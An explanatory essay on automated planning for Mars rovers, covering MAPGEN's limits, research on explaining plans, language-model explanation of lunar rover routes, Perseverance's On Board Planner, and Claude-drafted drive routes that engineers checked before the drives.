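Scientists could give MAPGEN constraints but had almost no way to state preferences. They could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not ask for it to be as close to 12:00 as possible. A scientist might want three images spread across the day, at 10:00, 12:30 and 15:00, but images at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00 would satisfy the constraints equally well. The human planner could get closer to what the scientist wanted by repeatedly tightening and loosening constraints, but Bresina and colleagues call this too slow and too primitive.

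When the developers began adding preferences to the Constraint Editor, they had to decide how to combine them. One approach judges a schedule by its least-satisfied preference, and another by the total satisfaction across all preferences. If three scientists each want the same hour of good light, the two approaches can favour different schedules.

Human planners also sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged a plan. EUROPA could not work out the ranges of a plan that contained a violation, so MAPGEN kept its plan consistent at all times. APGEN on its own had let people break rules and fix the violations afterwards. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on but never got the chance to build it. Users also wanted to protect part of a plan from changes. Smith's later description of MAPGEN includes a way to "pin" activities in place and to choose which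 violations the software should repair, so the mission may have relaxed some of these limits over time.

### Smith's criticism: the planner comes in too late

In *Planning as an Iterative Process*, Smith (2012) calls MAPGEN quite successful but argues that it addressed only a small part of the problem. During the first year of the mission, scientists and engineers met every Martian night to choose the next day's goals. The geologists and atmospheric scientists wanted different measurements, and some wanted to drive to different places. At first they did not know what the rover could achieve, how much each goal was worth compared with the others, or even all their own preferences. They worked these out by proposing and comparing options. The team used MAPGEN only after choosing the goals, although it could have informed those choices.

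Smith wanted scientists to have a planner during that discussion, so that they could ask for a plan, find out what would fit, change their minds and ask again. He proposed three lines of research to make this possible.

The first was a natural way to limit how the software revises a plan. A scientist might want to keep activities A, B and C but have A done before 4pm. The second was software that returns several plans that differ in important ways. If nobody has decided how much a long drive is worth compared with a detailed study of one rock, the scientists learn more from seeing a plan built around each than from two versions of the same drive. The third was deeper explanation, to answer questions such as "Why wasn't goal G chosen?" and "What would happen if I delayed action A until 4pm?" For the second question, Smith suggested changing the plan and simulating the result. The software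 might then report that the delay would push back three other actions and make the rover miss its chance to photograph a certain rock in direct sunlight.

The developers' account supports Smith's diagnosis, because the scientists had only rough guidance on resources when they made their requests. His remedies are harder to judge, since the paper sets out a research agenda and reports no trial. They would also make explanation more important. A planner used in the scientists' meeting would have to satisfy many people who had never seen a nogood, whereas MAPGEN's explanations had to satisfy only one trained specialist, who could then speak to everyone else.

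### Explaining plans since then

Much of the later research follows a suggestion in Smith's paper. To answer a question like "Why A rather than B?", the software adds B to the problem as a constraint, plans again and compares the two plans. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) develops this method. The comparison shows the person how B makes the plan worse, or reveals an improvement that the software had missed. But with B added, the planner may find no plan at all. The 2021 paper does not try to explain these failures, which were the cases where MAPGEN's users had most needed help.

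Other researchers have worked on explaining planning failures. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* describes ways to show which constraints make a problem unsolvable. It also identifies two broad approaches to explanation: answering users' questions and abstraction, which means hiding detail to make a plan easier to follow. MAPGEN's developers had used abstraction when they compressed nogoods.

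*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes software that explains conflicts in terms of goals. A language model translates a person's question into a formal query, and the software answers with the smallest sets of goals the person would have to give up. If a scientist asked how to fit in another panorama, the answer might be to drop either the drive or two of the sky images. MAPGEN's users wanted this kind of answer in 2005, when their wish list included a way to ask what to remove or shorten to make room for one more imaging activity. A list of goals is much easier to discuss in a meeting than a list of ordering constraints, but it doesn't show whether the conflict is about time, energy or data storage.

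Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, tested a language model that explains a simulated rover's route plans. They based the task on VIPER, a NASA mission to look for ice near the Moon's pole. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites and reach an exit point. Each drilling takes 5.5 hours, which leaves 7.5 hours for driving and surveying. The rover's speed is uncertain. A separate planner chooses the route. The language model can rerun that planner under conditions the user sets, but it cannot change the planner's method or override its results. For instance, when the researchers forced a different order of sites, the journey grew from 20.15 to 24.45 hours, which exceeded the limit.

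The team wrote 115 questions that a science team might ask. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had access to the planner and the mission documents, 90.9% of its answers were faithful to the planner's results and the documents, compared with 26.7% without access. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and its verdicts matched the researchers' labels in 87.8% of a sample of 50. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5.4 rated only 65.3% of Claude's answers as faithful, but that figure is unreliable because GPT-5.4's verdicts matched the human labels only half the time.

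An answer can accurately reflect the planner's output and still fail to answer the question. GPT-5.4 made all the calls the researchers expected to the planner and other tools, with the right settings, on only 46.8% of the questions. Ho and colleagues note that other calls can sometimes also lead to a correct answer.

The assistant reliably handled requests for a single figure or a new run of the planner, but it was inconsistent on open questions about why the route went a certain way or how the planner worked. When asked in different wordings how the planner weighs the amount of ice at a site against uncertainty about that amount, it sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly claimed that uncertainty only broke ties. Someone who repeated the wrong answer in an approval meeting would be defending the plan with a rule the planner does not use.

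## Perseverance: planning on board and drives planned by a language model

The team that operates NASA's Perseverance rover has given two planning tasks to software. Since 5 October 2023, a program called the On Board Planner has run on the rover and scheduled its activities. It revises the schedule many times a day, too far from Earth for anyone to step in, whereas MAPGEN ran on Earth and searched for a plan only when a person told it to. In December 2025, engineers at JPL had Claude, a language model from Anthropic, draft the routes for two drives.

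### Time and energy lost to fixed schedules

Perseverance landed in February 2021, and for more than two years operators on Earth gave each activity a start time in advance. To do that, they had to predict how long the activity would take and how cold the hardware would be, since some of it needs heating before use. JPL (2024) attributes most of the difficulty of estimating resources to those two predictions. An activity that overran could spoil the next one, so operators assumed long durations and added a margin. When everything went well, the rover finished early and waited, often using energy to keep its computer on.

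In an invented example, a rover's schedule reserves 10:00 to 11:00 for studying a rock and 11:00 to 12:00 for photographing the sky, and a drive starts at 12:00. The rock actually takes 35 minutes and the sky 30, so the rover is idle for 25 minutes after the first activity and 30 after the second, or 55 minutes in all.

This waste matters more each year because the output of the rover's radioisotope generator keeps falling. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, gives that as a reason for changing how the mission plans. The new system, Simple Planner, has one part on the ground and one on the rover. On the ground, people choose the activities and state the constraints, such as the hours in which an activity may happen or another activity that must finish first. They can also mark an activity as optional. The On Board Planner then picks the times.

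The plans people now send to Mars are therefore close to the flexible plan that MAPGEN kept internally. JPL counts MAPGEN among the systems that led the mission to plan this way.

### Sixteen revisions a sol

The scheduler runs when a new plan takes effect and when the rover wakes up. According to JPL (2025), it also runs when an activity fails, when the rover vetoes or aborts one, and when one ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount. A timer can also start it. In the example, the early end of the rock study would trigger a run at 10:35, and the sky images could start then and end at 11:05. If the constraints allowed it and the motors were warm, the drive could start 55 minutes early.

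Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the rover revises its schedule 16 times a day on average. Each revision has to use little computation because the main computers are slow. Maimone, Verma and colleagues mention in *Roving on the Edge* a commercial processor, carried as part of the rover's helicopter equipment, that is more than 20 times as fast. To save computation, the scheduler does not backtrack, so once it has placed an activity, it does not move it to make room for another.

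Suppose a two-hour observation may run at any time between 10:00 and 16:00, a one-hour observation must start by 11:00, and the two cannot overlap. If the scheduler places the long one first, at 10:00, the short one cannot be scheduled. A scheduler that backtracked would move the long one to 11:00 and fit both. Without backtracking, the result depends on which observation the scheduler considers first, so on some sols the people on Earth need to consider that order.

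MAPGEN's developers made a similar trade-off when they let its search abandon some requests that might have fitted. But a MAPGEN user could see the rejected request and try to place it by hand. On Perseverance, an activity left out of the schedule has to wait for the scheduler's next run, and its time window may have closed by then.

### From half an hour to a whole sol

Development began in 2016. One goal was to start using the system 90 days after landing, but this took more than two and a half years. Waldram describes the problem as changing how the whole mission worked without disrupting it, so the team released the system in stages.

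The developers first tested the flight software mostly in simulation, on ordinary days and on unusual cases. They then moved to a high-fidelity copy of the rover on Earth, where the On Board Planner first controlled a drive in November 2022. The trials on Mars came in three parts:

- **About 30 minutes of control.** The software scheduled dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. It started some early or late and aborted any that ran too long.
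- **Sleep, heating and communication.** The activities were still dummies, but the software now shut the rover down, woke it up and heated hardware, sometimes while the rover slept.
- **An entire sol.** The software ran real science and engineering activities.

The team had written these plans carefully and well ahead of time, so the trials on Mars were a better test of the software than of the people who would use it against a daily deadline. A two-week rehearsal in August 2023 tested the people. Staff planned a sol, ran the plan on the rover's copy, and used the data that came back to plan the next. Missions rarely attempt this while operating a real rover. The rehearsal fully met every objective except heating hardware during the handover from one plan to the next, which it met only partly.

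More than 150 people attended training that July, which covered over ten hours of material in seven sessions. For about the first six months, the mission also had a temporary expert, the OBP Chair, who understood the scheduler's behaviour and helped check what was sent to the rover and what came back. The Chair also had to produce a version of the plan that recorded what the rover had done. The team now approves a range of possible schedules and finds out afterwards which one the rover followed, whereas a plan with fixed start times was already a fair guide to what the rover had done.

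Scientists had to accept this too. The developers told them that the software could shift the times of their activities, but that scientists would still choose the activities and the range of times allowed for each.

In the first version, activities could start early or late and take more or less time than planned, but they stayed in order. The second version could also reorder activities within the constraints, extend drives and add optional activities if there was enough time and energy. If the drive in the example could not start before 11:30, the first version would leave the rover idle from 11:05. The second could use the gap for an optional 20-minute film of dust devils. Waldram reports that atmospheric observations nearly always fit into the plan.

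One scientist was delighted when a dust devil film ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for catching one. This was partly luck, because the mission has kept the On Board Planner's feature for preferred times turned off. MAPGEN's users had wanted something similar, but Perseverance's developers judged that the feature was not worth the effort of testing it and preparing the team to use it. They kept several other features off for the same reason, including one that lets an activity expand to use spare time and one that handles complicated dependencies.

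Some hardware is also poorly suited to flexible timing. Turning the sample-handling arm's heater on and off puts extra load on the arm, so the planners have to keep the rover awake through several activities in a row when the scheduler might otherwise let it sleep.

### The record so far

By 29 January 2025, the On Board Planner had run 257 plans covering 429 sols, with 6,917 scheduling cycles and 7,810 activities. Staff had filed 159 anomaly reports for the whole mission since October 2023, of which 25 were connected with Simple Planner. None of those 25 forced a return to fixed schedules. The team did return to fixed schedules for a software update and for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. It could have done the same after an anomaly, which makes its decision to keep using the planner more convincing.

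Only six of the 25 reports concerned activities that failed. Waldram attributes one and a half of these to flight software, three and a half to flaws in the heating rules and one to a process on the ground. Engineers prepared the heating rules with new scripts that still needed checking by hand, and people made mistakes. Six cases are not many, but the pattern makes sense, because a scheduler that reliably applies its constraints will also apply incorrect ones.

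The mission has also had trouble using all the energy it saves. Its models on the ground are conservative and predict a lower battery charge than the rover actually has, so people plan less activity than the rover could carry out. Optional activities make up some of the difference. Planning on Earth has also been slower than the project hoped, averaging 6.5 hours against a goal of five.

Use has continued since then. Chien gives totals for December 2025 of more than 400 plans, 700 sols and 12,000 activities. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026), in the American Geophysical Union's magazine *Eos*, reports that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly.

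*First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (Aerospace America, 2026) cites a paper for a gain in science productivity of more than 10%. A gain of that size is believable, given how much slack the fixed schedules contained. The strength of the evidence depends on what counted as science and what the paper compared. Comparing sols before and after October 2023 would be risky, because Perseverance has since climbed out of its crater onto different ground and received other software updates. Simulating the same plans with fixed and flexible times would be a cleaner comparison. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to rank this figure against the mission staff's estimate for MAPGEN.

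### Routes drawn from orbit

The On Board Planner schedules the rover's drives, but people called rover planners normally choose where it goes. They study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, a navigation system called AutoNav maps the ground ahead and steers around obstacles. The rover planners can also mark keep-out zones that AutoNav must avoid. Perseverance had covered about 75% of its distance using AutoNav up to 11 December 2025, according to Maimone and colleagues.

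Claude set the waypoints for Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. The main accounts are Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* and JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

The engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed high-resolution orbital images and slope data, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path out of ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

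By critiquing its own route this way, the model can catch a segment that runs over a boulder visible in the image. It is much less likely to catch a hazard the image does not show, because it reviews the route using the same evidence it used to plan it.

Next, the engineers ran the commands through the rover simulation that the mission uses every day, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says it was to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards. The simulation may well have done both. But the number of variables is not a good measure of how well it tested the route. JPL calls them telemetry variables, which are readings from the rover, and in a simulation these can all look normal even if the map is missing a patch of loose sand on the route.

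Human planners have also misjudged loose sand. On the climb up the crater rim, the team expected one hillside to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The wheels slipped so much that many drives stopped early. The planners eventually noticed rocks poking through on the northern side, guessed that it might be less slippery, and got the rover up that way. A simulation based on their first assumption about the soil would not have revealed the problem with the original route.

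After the simulation, the rover drivers reviewed the route using ground-level images that Claude had not seen. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there than Claude had. Anthropic describes all the changes as minor. The team then sent the commands to Mars, and Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

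### Did people plan these drives?

JPL writes that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which seems to contradict Anthropic's account of the ripples. Both can be true if JPL means only the first draft, in which Claude chose the waypoints without a human planner's help. Human drivers then adjusted the waypoints before the rover moved.

JPL and Anthropic also disagree about which images Claude used, and this conflict is harder to resolve. JPL says Claude used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. Anthropic says that planners use both orbital images and images from the rover's own cameras, and that Claude had not seen the ground-level images that led to the change. Anthropic's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and the company is admitting a limitation in its own product. JPL's statement would be true if it referred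 only to the orbital images.

AutoNav also contributed to the result. JPL's reconstruction of the second drive shows the rover evaluating possible paths as it drove, and a separate map shows Claude's planned route next to the one the rover took. The drives are good evidence that Claude could place waypoints that, after light editing, AutoNav could safely connect. Neither account compares Claude's waypoints with ones that a human planner drew for the same ground.

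The engineers estimate that Claude will cut route-planning time in half. This is a prediction, not a measurement from the two drives, and it isn't clear whether it includes the time people spend reviewing the route. If it doesn't, Claude may not save any time overall.

Saving time would help JPL because its robotic operations team has shrunk. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the team between September 2024 and December 2025, a loss of 53%, and that budget cuts allowed the mission to replace only 40% of them. But a smaller team has fewer people to spot omissions in a draft.

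The demonstration does not seem to have become routine in 2026. That October, JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still said that rover planners on Earth chose the waypoints, though one phrase in a news release cannot rule out further drives planned with Claude. By then the rover had travelled 45.2 kilometres, about 1% of it on the two December drives.

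### Testing the scheduler, testing the route

JPL could test the On Board Planner thoroughly before relying on it, because the same program makes every schedule and has to keep within the constraints people give it. Unless the program has a bug, people do not need to check again that each new plan respects its time windows, so they can concentrate on checking whether the windows are right. The planner also works from the rover's actual state, so it can correct some of the errors people make when they predict from Earth how a sol will go.

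Claude's routes have no such guarantee. The engineers could tell the model to avoid sand ripples, but it could still draw a path through them, so someone has to test each new route. The simulation does part of that testing, and AutoNav gives some protection during the drive, but neither replaces a driver who looks at the ground-level images and sees that a corridor is narrower than it appeared from orbit.

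That review could take nearly as long as drawing the route if the driver has to study every metre of the ground again. Showing Claude the ground-level images would be an obvious improvement, and might have prevented the one error that Anthropic describes. To review less, though, the team would need to know how often drivers catch mistakes in Claude's drafts that the simulation missed. Two short drives are far too few to estimate that rate.
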